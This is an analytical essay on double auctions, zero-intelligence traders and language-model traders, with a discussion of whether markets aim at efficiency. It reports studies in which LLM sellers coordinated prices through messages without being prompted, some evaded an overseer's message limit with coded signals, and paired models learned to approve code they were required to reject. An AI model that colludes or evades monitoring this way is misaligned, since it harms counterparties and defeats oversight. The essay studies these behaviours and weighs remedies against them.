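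The theorem does not explain the size of GPT-5.4's losses, though. The unavoidable loss shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join, because each has less influence over the price and more rivals who might take the trade. With eleven on each side, it should be small. The loss also depends on values being spread over a range. If the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, there is no loss, because a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. GPT-5.4's traders had good reason to hold out for a while, but held out much longer than their interests required.

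### Showing traders each other's values

Revealing everyone's values and costs made outcomes worse in *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that private information isn't the whole problem. The paper tested ten models, most of them newer than those in Smith's market. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, with no chance to revise it. The market paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second highest with the second lowest and so on, and each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was high enough.

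In one version, the traders learned how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In the other, they also learned the exact amounts. These are the shares of the possible surplus that five of the models captured:

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
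| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |

For the two models with the largest losses, the market still paired the right traders. If every profitable pair had traded, they would have captured over 99% of the surplus. But with every model, sellers asked for more once they knew what buyers could pay, and with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash, buyers bid further below their values. If a buyer with a value of 100 bids 40 and a seller with a cost of 20 asks 80, each is trying to keep 60 of the 80 they could gain by trading, so they don't trade. Losses were greatest where even the least profitable of the efficient trades had a wide margin, because traders had more to bargain over.

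The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem cannot account for these losses, because the traders had no private information left. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports that full information did not stop prices from converging when people traded in ordinary double auctions, although market power did. The models probably did worse because they had to get the price right the first time, whereas people in a continuous auction can see that a price is too greedy and try another.

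Language models can do well under suitable rules. With rankings alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro captured 97% of the surplus, compared with 70% in Smith's market, where it had to decide when to stop haggling. The markets also differed in size and in what the traders knew, so the gap cannot be attributed to the matching rule alone.

Exact information did prevent one kind of mistake. Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of models bargain over a single good. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept an offer that would have left it worse off in 8.9% of negotiations where it knew only its own value or cost, and in none where it also knew the other side's.

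## Can traders that learn undo the efficiency that the rules provide?

If a new market rule made it profitable for sellers to hold out for higher prices, ZI-C sellers would still choose their asking prices at random. Gode and Sunder's simulations therefore show how well a set of rules works when traders don't adapt to it. Even a very simple program can adapt if it keeps track of its profits, and its new behaviour may be worse for the market than random bidding.

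Random traders also make their mistakes independently. When one ZI-C seller asks too much, another is probably asking less. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* notes that programs trained on similar data, or running on the same model, may make the same mistakes. It cites a 2025 evaluation of AI shopping agents by Allouah and colleagues, which found systematic biases that depended strongly on the model. If every seller in the five-unit market asked 9.50, only the buyer at 10 could buy, and efficiency would be at most 60%.

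### What a cartel costs

Higher prices do not in themselves make a market less efficient. Suppose the sellers in the five-unit market, whose costs are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, stop competing for the buyers at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2:

| What the sellers do | Units traded | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete, with every trade at 5.50 | 3 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 100% |
| Charge the three best buyers 9.50, 7.50 and 5.50 | 3 | 1.50 | 13.50 | 100% |
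| Charge everyone 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 93% |
| Charge everyone 8, with the seller at 7 replacing the seller at 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 67% |
| Charge everyone 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 60% |

In the second row, the cartel takes 6 from the buyers and no surplus is lost. This is hard to arrange, because the cartel needs to know roughly what each buyer would pay. It also needs the sellers at 7 and 9 to stay out, since either could profitably undercut the price of 9.50.

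A cartel that charges everyone the same price earns the most at a price of 8. The buyer who values the good at 6 then drops out, and the market loses a trade worth 1. Efficiency is lower in the fourth row because the cartel shares out its sales, so a high-cost seller displaces a low-cost one. Efficiency falls only when a worthwhile trade isn't made or the wrong trader makes it.

### How a simple program learns not to undercut

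Sellers can learn to keep prices high without instructions or messages. The standard demonstration comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their sellers used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates of how much profit each price will bring in the long run, with separate estimates for each situation, such as each combination of last period's prices. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each period it updates the estimate for the price it charged:

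new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profits count.

Suppose two sellers with no costs can each charge 5 or 3. Each period, two customers buy one unit each. Both buy from the cheaper seller, or one buys from each seller if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge 5, each earns 5. If only one charges 3, it earns 6 and the other earns nothing. If both charge 3, each earns 3.

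With a δ of 0.9, charging 5 forever is worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50. If the rival never reacted, undercutting in every period would be worth 60. But suppose the rival reacts to a cut by charging 3 for two periods, during which both earn 3, and then both return to 5. A cut is then worth:

6 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.729 × 50 = 47.6

If a learner occasionally tries a cut, its estimate of what cutting is worth will drift towards 47.6, below the 50 it gets by leaving the price alone. This happens even if the learner doesn't know it has a rival. The rival also has a simple reason to match the cut, since it earns nothing while it stays at 5 but earns 3 once it matches.

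Calvano and colleagues observed roughly this. Their programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, and a price cut set off a limited period of punishment and then a gradual return to high prices. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of sellers.

People can collude too, so Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put human sellers into the same kind of market as learning programs. With two sellers, prices stayed the same or rose as programs replaced people. With three sellers, programs weakened competition only if most sellers used a program and the human sellers were inexperienced.

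Sellers in these markets post prices, and buyers accept or refuse them. In a double auction, buyers can also hold out for a better price, so the results don't necessarily apply there.

### Learning traders in financial markets

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators that had private information about an asset and learned to trade by reinforcement learning. A speculator that buys heavily on good news pushes up the price, which reduces everyone's profit, so speculators as a group earn more if they all hold back. The programs learned to hold back without any agreement or communication.

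Dou and colleagues identify two causes. When there was little random trading and many investors paid little attention to information, the speculators learned to punish rivals who traded too aggressively. In other conditions, they held back because of a flaw in how they learned, which the paper calls over-pruning. The profit on a large order depends heavily on what random traders do. After some bad luck, a learner stops placing large orders, so it never discovers that the poor results were only chance. Good luck does less lasting damage because the learner keeps placing the orders that look profitable and soon corrects its estimate.

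Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly for punishment. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to break from the cartel for one period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the copy and the original. In Calvano and colleagues' pricing game, Q-learners responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the seller that cut first was worse off for it.

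In a trading market, Q-learners limited their trading nearly as much as a cartel would, but when one of them stopped doing so, it profited and the others did not react. Learners that ignored future profits, and so could not be deterred by punishment, limited their trading even more. When there was very little random trading, Q-learners did react to a deviation, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

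In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion, asking how there can be a secret agreement when the researchers themselves say there was no agreement or intent. Tran and Yu use the word only where traders punish those who deviate. Punishment is a more useful test than intent because the remedy depends on it. Removing the threat of punishment might break up a cartel, but it would not change the behavior of programs that have learned the wrong lesson from bad luck.

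Speculators who hold back make prices less informative, but the asset is worth the same to everyone, so these results provide little evidence about allocative efficiency. Electricity markets are closer to Gode and Sunder's setting because power stations have different costs. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) reports that learning bidders in these markets also sometimes kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

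### Sellers that can send messages

Language models, unlike Q-learners, can discuss prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) set up a market with five buyers who valued each unit at $100 and five sellers whose cost per unit was $80. Each trader could trade one unit in each of 30 rounds. They call this a continuous double auction, but the software collected everyone's quotes and matched them at the end of each round, so it was closer to a batch auction. The price of each trade was the average of the bid and the ask.

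The traders saw recent quotes and trades, kept notes from round to round and had instructions to maximise profit. In the main version, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers. Sellers soon used the messages to fix prices, although the prompt had not suggested it. One wrote, "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now". Agrawal and colleagues ran ten sessions with messages and ten without, using GPT-4.1 for the sellers.

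A second language model read the sellers' private reasoning, but not their messages, and scored it for signs of coordination. When sellers could communicate, these scores were clearly higher, and the sellers' asks were also higher and became more alike over time.

The researchers then added two kinds of pressure. In some sessions, they gave sellers a message from the chief executive saying that the company was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission them if margins were poor. In others, they warned sellers in the prompt that an overseer was reading their messages. If the overseer gave the highest score for collusion, the software limited all the sellers' messages to five characters for the rest of the session.

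The last column below is a rough estimate, obtained by dividing the sellers' total profit by the average profit per trade:

| Sellers' conditions | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Implied trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
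| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Every trade in this market produced a surplus of $20, so efficiency is the number of trades divided by 150. By this estimate it was about 53% without messages and 29% with them. With messages, the sellers got a slightly better price but seem to have lost so many sales that they earned less in total, so they were not a successful cartel. The buyers lost as well.

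The difference in profit is uncertain, however. The 95% confidence interval runs from $381 to $521 with messages and from $385 to $919 without. The intervals for the average price also overlap. The evidence that messages made sellers coordinate is stronger than the evidence on how that coordination affected the market.

The overseer lowered prices, but not when sellers were also under pressure from the chief executive. That pressure may have raised prices without collusion, because it gave each seller a reason to care more about its average price than about its total profit. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may simply have become more reluctant to lower their prices.

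Results also varied with the model. Groups of GPT-4.1 sellers traded at an average of $91.44 and groups of Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers at $88.63. Mixed groups traded at $89.37 and made the highest total profit, though again the intervals overlap.

### Rising prices without messages

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated an energy market in which prices rose even though the sellers could not communicate with one another. Ten households with solar panels sold spare electricity to ten others. Buyers could always buy from the grid at 20 cents per unit, and sellers could always sell to it at 10 cents, so any price in between was better for both. In each of 100 rounds, the market collected one quote from every trader and set a single price.

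When GPT-5 mini chose all the quotes, the price rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end. A buyer's gain per unit fell from 6 cents to 2, while a seller's rose from 4 to 8. The amount traded stayed high, so surplus moved from buyers to sellers without shrinking much. Lotfi and colleagues explain that each sale at a higher price encouraged sellers to ask for a little more. Buyers kept accepting because even 18 cents was better than 20.

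Lotfi and colleagues also tested a simpler learner, which records the average profit from each price it has tried and usually picks the one with the highest average. It needed about 40 rounds to trade reliably, and its price settled at about 16.5 cents. This program keeps no record of its rivals' actions, so it could not have been punishing them for undercutting.

A third group of traders bid at random between 10 and 20 cents, so they were effectively ZI-C traders. The study is therefore a rare case of language models and ZI-C traders operating under the same rules, though the rules differ from those of Smith's market. The random traders traded less than the language models throughout. When each trader makes one random quote per round, supply and demand should cross near 15 cents, and only about half the electricity should be traded. The market was more efficient with the language models,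 but buyers got less and less of the benefit.

Learning from experience can also make a program do worse than random bidding. When the researchers raised both grid prices by 7 cents, the language models adjusted at once, but the simple learner kept quoting prices that had worked before. It made fewer successful trades than the random traders, whose price range moved with the grid prices.

### When is a high price evidence of collusion?

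Agrawal and colleagues call any price above $90 supracompetitive. But five buyers will each take a unit at any price below $100, and five sellers will each supply one at any price above $80. Supply equals demand at every price between $80 and $100, so $98 is as much a competitive equilibrium price as $90. The $90 benchmark is only the price that divides the gains equally. The energy market has the same problem, because its 15-cent benchmark is the midpoint of a range of equilibrium prices.

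Adding one more seller would make the test much clearer. With five buyers and six sellers whose costs are each $80, one seller is always left over and has a reason to undercut the others, so the competitive price is $80, and a price that stayed at $95 would need an explanation.

In a small pilot without that extra seller, Cahyono (2026, *Sticky Collusion*) ran Agrawal and colleagues' market with GPT-6-Luna, a much newer model, and gave sellers both messages and pressure from the chief executive. After 20 rounds, only one of five sessions was trading above $92. In every session, all five sellers asked the same price.

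Cahyono then continued each session in several versions, including one that removed the pressure and erased the sellers' memories and messages. The price stayed the same for ten rounds in every version. The sellers with no memory had read the public record of trades and matched its prices. No seller in this market gains by undercutting, since each can sell only one unit per round and is already selling it, so prices can stay identical and steady without a cartel.

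Struski and colleagues raise the more general problem that high prices are evidence of collusion only if the same traders would otherwise have reached the competitive price. In their version of Smith's market, GPT-5.4 mini's prices averaged above the competitive price in every round, although sellers could not communicate privately. One-cent price cuts are also ambiguous. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that sellers may use them to signal a wish to cooperate, but in Smith's market models on both sides moved a cent at a time simply to get a better deal.

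Agrawal and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by comparing the same models with and without messages. The difference between the two sets of sessions is an estimate of the effect of messages, whatever price GPT-4.1 sellers would reach without them.

Comparing prices with even a perfect benchmark would not show why they are high. Tran and Yu trained copies of a small language model to set prices against one of two rivals. One rival always copied the model's last price, and the model learned to keep its price high. The other kept undercutting the model, which learned to match the cuts. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself, and both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

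The researchers then forced one seller in each pair to cut its price by 10%. In the first pair, the other seller did not respond, and the first seller profited from the cut. In the second, the other seller matched the cut in full, and the first seller lost money. Only the second pair was enforcing high prices, and it did so in only four of nine training runs. Nobody could have distinguished the pairs by their prices or profits.

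What the models write is not a reliable sign of coordination either. Tran and Yu let traders run by one model exchange messages, and about 80% of the messages proposed acting together. But no message threatened punishment, and no trader reacted when another deviated. This is a reason to be cautious about coordination scores based on a model's reasoning.

### What a market operator could enforce

An exchange cannot order a program to compete, but it can decide which quotes and messages to let through.

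The market could reject any quote beyond a price limit that the trading program's owner has registered. The ZI-C simulations in effect tested this rule with perfectly accurate limits. Struski and colleagues only wrote the limit into the prompt, and no double auction experiment seems to have compared enforced limits with written ones for language models. Cahyono cites a related result from a market where firms choose how much to produce. A rule against collusion was unreliable when it appeared only in the prompt, but worked when the researchers enforced it. Even enforced price limits would not stop a cartel, because a seller with a cost of 1 can ask 9.50 and stay well within its limit.

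A larger minimum price step would shorten the haggling that made GPT-5.4 miss so many trades. Five-cent steps would close the same gap with a fifth as many quotes as one-cent steps. But a larger step might also help a cartel, because a seller would have to cut its price by more to undercut the others. Researchers have begun to study the step size with learning algorithms. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) cites a paper on how the step size affects collusion in electronic markets. Struski and colleagues used only one-cent steps, so we can't tell from their results how much a larger step would help language models.

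Clearing old quotes after a trade made a very large difference to ZI-C traders in LiCalzi and colleagues' simulations. It would probably matter less to programs that can revise their quotes whenever they get a turn. Nobody appears to have tested language models with only that rule changed.

Of these four rules, only limits on messages have been tested directly against collusion among language models in a double auction, and the results were mixed. Agrawal and colleagues introduced the five-character limit together with a warning and an overseer, so its separate effect is unknown. Some sellers got around it by sending "wait" or a downward arrow. An exchange also controls only its own channels, and prices in the energy market rose without any messages.

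Other remedies have worked in other kinds of market. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) cites a study of advertising auctions in which learning bidders stopped colluding when the winner paid the second-highest bid instead of the highest. The paper's own method adds a penalty to the learning rule, so an exchange could require it only if it had some control over how owners train their programs.

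Another possibility is to reset the programs by erasing their memories. In Cahyono's main experiment, pairs of language models checked each other's code and learned to approve work that the rules required them to reject. Most kept doing so after the reward for it stopped, but erasing both models' memories ended it in every case. In the market pilot, erasing the sellers' memories changed nothing, because they could still see past prices. Hiding those prices might help, but *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* cites evidence that learning sellers collude only slightly less when they cannot observe their rivals' actions clearly. Hiding prices would also remove information that honest traders use to decide what to bid.

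## Does anything inside the market aim at efficiency?

An efficient allocation doesn't require any participant to intend it. Traders who seek profit don't aim at efficiency, even in markets where they achieve it. When language-model sellers used messages to raise prices, they were trying to make money, and the market lost trades. ZI-C traders don't even seek profit, and their markets still captured nearly all the surplus.

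The participants are still part of the explanation, because their values and costs define efficiency. Suppose three buyers in the five-unit market buy from the three cheapest sellers. If these buyers value the good at 10, 8 and 6, efficiency is 100%. If the third buyer instead values it at 4, and the buyer who values it at 6 goes without, efficiency is 87%. The bids, asks and prices could be identical in both cases.

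The no-loss constraint ties random traders' quotes to what a unit is worth to them. Without it, price priority could not favour buyers with high values and sellers with low costs. Refusing losses also takes some rationality, as Tubaro argues, so even ZI-C traders contribute something to the market's efficiency.

### Intelligence in the rules

Sunder attributes most of the intelligence to the market's design. He writes that the ability to extract surplus appears to be "embedded in the rules and structure of markets", and he describes markets as artifacts that help societies overcome their members' cognitive limits. He compares markets to a bird's feather. Many of the feather's bright colours come from the way tiny fibres scatter light, not from pigment, so if you crush it, it turns brown or grey although all its material is still there.

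The word "artifact" comes from the economist and artificial intelligence researcher Herbert Simon. Simon pointed out that engineers can build a safe bridge without the right theory of subatomic particles, because a system's behaviour usually depends only on the rough features of the level below. In *Markets as Artifacts*, Sunder (2002) applies this to economics and concludes that a science of markets need not be built on a science of individual behaviour.

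The analogy is good, but even a rough description of steel has to include its strength. For traders, the equivalent of strength is refusing losses, and replacing ZI-C traders with ZI-U traders, who accept them, is like building the bridge out of clay. The claim that allocative efficiency is "largely independent" of individual behaviour therefore holds only among traders who refuse losses. Mousavi and Sunder (2023) say more cautiously that outcomes that emerge from a structure may have "some robustness" to variations in behaviour, even if nobody in it acts strategically.

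Some evidence of this robustness comes from harder problems. Sunder cites his work with Karim Jamal on double auctions for assets whose value depends on an uncertain event. Some traders in these simulations updated their probabilities correctly, by Bayes' rule, and others used rules of thumb that psychologists know to be biased. The markets converged to the same equilibrium with either kind of trader.

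Individual rationality isn't enough to produce an orderly market either. Tubaro connects Gode and Sunder's result with the 1970s Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, which shows that consumers who all maximise their utility can together produce a market demand with almost no regular shape. If random programs can produce order that perfectly rational people sometimes don't, it is reasonable to look for the source of that order in the way people interact.

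#### Pencil and paper

The philosopher Andy Clark reached a similar view from the study of the mind. In *Economic Reason*, he describes human reason as a series of quick adaptive responses that depend heavily on structures outside the head. Someone who knows the multiplication table only up to nine can multiply two six-digit numbers with pencil and paper, because the written procedure breaks the problem into manageable steps. Clark thinks firms and other institutions work in much the same way.

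He uses this to explain why textbook economics, despite its unrealistic psychology, predicts some things well, including the results of double auction experiments. He writes that individuals become "interchangeable cogs in a larger machine" where policies, customs and competition tightly constrain what they do. Gallagher, Mastrogiorgio and Petracca (2019) discuss this passage in *Economic Reasoning and Interaction in Socially Extended Market Institutions* and place zero-intelligence traders at the extreme end of such interchangeability.

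The comparison with arithmetic suits the 1993 experiment well. A ZI-C trader only has to keep its price on the right side of its own value or cost, and the auction does the ranking and matching. But if the multiplication table is wrong, the procedure will produce a wrong answer just as smoothly. The comparison also suggests that the auction doesn't aim at efficiency, since nobody thinks pencil and paper try to get the right answer.

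Gallagher and colleagues object that Clark treats the market too much as a fixed external tool. Buyers and sellers create a market by dealing with one another, and the rules leave them room for strategy. A firm may change its price to see how a competitor reacts, for example, or a buyer may haggle partly to build trust with a seller. The objection hardly applies to ZI-C traders, who do none of this, but it is a good reason not to treat them as a model of everything that happens in a market.

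#### Explanation without psychology

Clark drew on "Rational Choice and Social Theory", a 1994 article by Debra Satz and John Ferejohn that Protevi (2016) summarises in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*. Rational choice theory explains behaviour by assuming that people choose whatever best serves their preferences. Satz and Ferejohn argue that the theory need not describe anyone's thoughts and that it works best where people have little choice.

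Satz and Ferejohn's main example is the firm. Under strong competition, firms that don't make enough money disappear, so the survivors behave as if they were maximising profits, whatever their managers believe or want. Similarly, political parties that compete for office are more predictable than individual voters, and peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risk. In each case, one could replace the individuals and still see the same pattern. Satz and Ferejohn accept that people have beliefs and desires, but think the constraints explain more. They require only that a structural explanation be compatible with some account of what individuals do.

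Gode and Sunder had carried out such a replacement a year earlier, replacing students with programs. Their experiment goes beyond Satz and Ferejohn's examples in one respect, because ZI-C traders don't behave even as if they were maximising anything, and no competition removes the bad ones. But it also shows that a structural explanation has to specify which replacements it allows, since using ZI-U traders instead destroyed the pattern.

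Ferejohn (2002), in *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 1*, discusses an objection from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a genuine causal explanation of what people do must follow how they actually deliberate. The objection doesn't apply to ZI-C markets, because the code fully specifies how each trader picks its price. It does apply to the student markets, because the students didn't bid at random. The ZI-C results show that random bidding within a limit would have been enough for high efficiency, but the student markets may have become efficient in a different way.

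#### Markets as machines

Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics, goes further than Clark and treats the market itself as the computer. In *Fecund, Cheap and Out of Control*, Mirowski and Somefun (2000) contrast the research programme that models economic agents as flawed computers with the one they prefer, which models markets as evolving computational entities.

A double auction can be seen as a machine that stores the best bid and the best ask and follows rules for handling each new quote. The rules work the same way whatever a trader's reasons for naming a price, and whether the trader is a person or a program. Mirowski calls such machines "markomata", and according to EconoSpeak's *Mirowski On The Market Crash* (2010), a report of one of his talks, he sees them as algorithms that evolve in competition with one another. The general approach has spread, and *Steps toward an Ecology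 of Markets* (2025) describes economic sociologists and evolutionary economists as converging on a view of markets as sets of rules for exchange.

According to LiCalzi and colleagues, Mirowski concludes from the zero-intelligence experiments that, under controlled circumstances, researchers can ignore people's cognitive abilities and study what the rules of a market cause. The method is sound, because a researcher who keeps the traders' behaviour fixed can attribute any change in the results to the rules. But it doesn't show that the traders' behaviour has no effect.

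Mirowski also doesn't think that markets are always good at what they compute. *Inherent Vice* (Mirowski 2010) attributes the financial crisis of 2007–8 to the structure of markets and rejects explanations based on flaws in people's behaviour. Its subtitle refers to "the tendency of markets to undermine themselves". If the rules explain why a market does well, they should also explain why it does badly, and neither explanation requires the rules to have an aim.

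### Does the auction correct its mistakes?

A river reliably reaches the sea without aiming for it, so a reliable outcome doesn't show that a process has a goal. Philosophers of biology, including Ernest Nagel, have suggested a stricter test that still doesn't require a mind. A process is directed at a goal if it can reach that goal from different starting points and compensates for disturbances. The human body passes this test for temperature because it sweats when it gets too hot and shivers when it gets too cold.

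The five-unit market can be put through the same test. Its buyers value the good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and its sellers have costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The last column assumes that the buyer in question gets a unit in the last three cases and that everything else goes as well as it can:

| Disturbance | Response of the auction | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer at 10 now values a unit at 3 and lowers the limit on their bids to 3 | The auction favours the buyers at 8 and 6, who should now trade | 100% |
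| The same buyer's value falls to 3, but the limit stays at 10 | The auction still favours this buyer | 80% |
| The buyer at 4 happens to buy from the seller at 1 | None, because the buyer cannot resell the unit | 87% |
| The buyer at 2 bids 9 by mistake | The auction gives this bid priority | 73% |

The auction does well in the first case without anyone having to announce that a value has changed or work out the new equilibrium, which is now two units at a price between 4 and 5. The same rules also worked without adjustment in each of Gode and Sunder's five markets.

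The second case shows that the auction favours traders according to the limits they obey, whether or not those limits match what the good is worth to them. In the first case, the correction came from the buyer's lower limit.

In the last case, giving priority to the highest bid, which normally raises efficiency, makes the mistake worse by putting the buyer with the lowest value first. A system that aimed at efficiency would need some way to check the bid. The auction has none, and it also does nothing to restore a removed rule. When LiCalzi and colleagues stopped clearing the book after each trade, their markets of 200 random traders consistently lost about half the surplus.

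The third case depends on the ban on resale. If the buyer at 4 could sell the unit to the buyer at 6, they would share a gain of 2 and efficiency would return to 100%. The random trading process that Hurwicz and colleagues studied allows resale and moves toward an efficient allocation from any starting point, so it would continue to do so even if someone shuffled everybody's goods halfway through. It therefore passes much more of the test than Gode and Sunder's auction, though it also depends on traders refusing losses.

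Even fully passing the test would be weak evidence that a system aims at a result. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom whenever someone pushes it, but few people would say it is trying to get there. Failing the test is more informative, because it is hard to see how a system could aim at a result if it never acts on departures from that result.

People do respond to disturbances, so human traders might supply the aim that the rules lack. A buyer whose bids keep failing will raise them, and this often completes a worthwhile trade. To tell whether the buyer is aiming at profit or efficiency, we need a disturbance that makes the two conflict. A chance to fix prices does this, since a cartel can gain while the market loses trades. Sellers who take that chance are aiming at profit, and any efficiency they produced before was a side effect.

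### Could a market be an agent?

Another possibility is that the market as a whole has an aim that none of its parts has, just as a person wants things though no single neuron does. *Minds and markets as complex systems* (Johnson, Schotanus and Kelso, 2024) reviews research that treats both minds and markets as complex adaptive systems, so the comparison is not far-fetched.

Economists are in a weak position to dismiss the idea of a group agent out of hand. Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, observes that they have little sympathy for the idea of a group mind, yet treat whole families as consumers in demand theory. Becker's impulsive "households" are an example. Ross (2012) adds that an abstract concept of agency needs justifying like any other scientific concept, but that its abstractness is no argument against it.

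Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for such a justification in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. An agent needs:

- representations of how things are
- motives, which specify how things should be
- the capacity to act on both, by intervening when things are not as the motives specify

These conditions don't require consciousness. List and Pettit illustrate them with a small robot that moves around a table, looks for fallen cylinders and stands them up.

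A double auction arguably has representations, because its order book records the best bid and the best ask. But the book doesn't record traders' values or costs, so the auction cannot represent the surplus or how much of it the traders have missed. A bid of 5 looks the same whether it comes from the buyer who values the good at 10 or the buyer who values it at 6.

The auction can also act in a limited way, by completing trades and deleting quotes. If it is an agent at all, its most plausible goal is a book in which no bid meets or exceeds an ask. Whenever a new quote disturbs this state, the auction restores it by completing a trade, much as the robot stands up a cylinder. A market can meet this goal at any level of efficiency. After the five trades in the first section, efficiency is 33%, but the book is empty and the auction has nothing left to do.

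The traders and the auction taken together don't aim at efficiency either. Between them they have all the information needed to calculate the surplus, but nobody combines it, and the group has no procedure for judging or rejecting an allocation. Whether a group is an agent is a separate question from whether its allocations are efficient. If the same ten traders formed a committee, told one another their values and costs, and voted on who should get the units, they could well meet List and Pettit's conditions for group agency. The committee might still produce a worse allocation than the auction, because its members would have reasons to exaggerate.

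The company that runs an exchange is a much better candidate for a group agent than the auction is, because it has a board that can form views about the market and change the rules.

### How much credit do the rules deserve?

Even if neither the traders nor the rules aim at efficiency, both can contribute to it. There is no general answer to how much each contributes, as a small example will show. Gode and Sunder seemed to give one when they wrote that human motives and abilities have a "second-order" effect at best.

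A seller with a cost of 0 has one unit and accepts any bid. Two buyers value it at 1 and 0.4. The seller either picks a buyer at random or takes the highest bid, and the buyers either bid at random over the whole range from 0 to 1 or stay within their values. Expected efficiency is:

| | Seller picks at random | Highest bid wins |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers ignore their values | 70% | 70% |
| Buyers stay within their values | 70% | 88% |

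The priority rule adds nothing if the buyers ignore their values, and the no-loss constraint adds nothing if the seller ignores the bids. Together they add 18 percentage points. Whichever is introduced second adds all 18, so crediting each with what it adds when the other is already in place gives a total of 36 points, twice the actual improvement.

Asking what share of the 18 points comes from the rule is like asking what share of a rectangle's area comes from its length. If a rectangle is 5 metres long and 3 metres wide, none of its 15 square metres belongs to the length alone. One could split the improvement equally by averaging over the two orders in which the rule and the constraint could be added, but that would be a convention for sharing credit and wouldn't measure a separate effect of the rule.

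The gain from giving priority to the highest bid also depends on the rule it replaces. With buyers who never bid above their values, selling to the lowest bidder would have given an efficiency of 52%, so switching to the highest bidder would have added 36 points, compared with 18 when the seller had been choosing a bidder at random.

Statistical methods can measure how much of the variation in efficiency across a set of markets is associated with the rules and how much with the traders, but the result depends on which markets are in the set. If it contains only ZI-C traders and students under the 1993 rules, the type of trader makes very little difference. If it also contains ZI-U traders, the type of trader matters a great deal. If it contains only ZI-C traders but varies the resampling rule, the rules account for all the variation. Gode and Sunder's "second-order" claim fairly summarizes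 the first comparison, but it does not hold for markets in general.

A legal parallel from Gallagher and colleagues suggests a deeper reason. The tasks of defence lawyers, judges and prosecutors make sense only in relation to one another. Similarly, calling out "60" is a bid only where some rule or custom commits the speaker to pay, and a matching rule produces nothing until somebody makes a quote.

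Causal questions do have answers when they specify what changes and what stays the same:

- With the auction and the schedules fixed, does removing the no-loss constraint lower efficiency? It did in all five of the 1993 markets, by very different amounts.
- With ZI-C traders, does clearing the book after each trade raise efficiency? It did in LiCalzi and colleagues' simulations, whatever the size of the market.
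- How wide a range of traders can a given set of rules cope with? This is probably the best way to test Sunder's claim that efficiency is embedded in the rules. A continuous auction coped with Gode and Sunder's students and with ZI-C traders, but a similar one coped badly with GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4's traders often ran out of time because they improved their quotes by a cent at a time. A longer session, a larger minimum step or bolder bidding might each have saved a particular trade. All three explanations can be correct, though the first two concern the rules and the last concerns the traders. Which is most useful depends on what someone can change.

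### Purposes without intentions

People who ascribe purposes to institutions have a good reply to the tests above. A heart's purpose is to pump blood, although it doesn't represent blood and can't replace a valve that a surgeon removes. On one widely held view, pumping is its purpose because hearts exist today as a result of having pumped blood in the past. It would be unfair to demand more of a market. Sunder suggests that double auctions may have evolved in human societies because they help the people who use them survive. If so, the auction's purpose could be to allocate goods efficiently, even if nothing in it represents or pursues efficiency.

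*Comparative Ecology* proposes measuring the intelligence of an ecosystem, a term it extends to markets, by its ability to solve problems that someone poses from outside. An experimenter who assigns values and costs to traders poses such a problem, and a double auction with ZI-C traders solves it nearly every time. By this measure the market has some intelligence, and Sunder's phrase about intelligence in the rules is more than a metaphor. But a pocket calculator also has some intelligence by this measure, so the measure doesn't settle whether anything in the market aims at efficiency.

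The argument from evolution is stronger, but it needs historical evidence that the experiments cannot provide. Gode and Sunder chose their auction rules, and those rules never competed with others. Efficiency is the purpose of a real double auction only if its rules spread or survived because they allocated goods well, rather than because they were quick, brought in fees or suited the brokers who wrote them.

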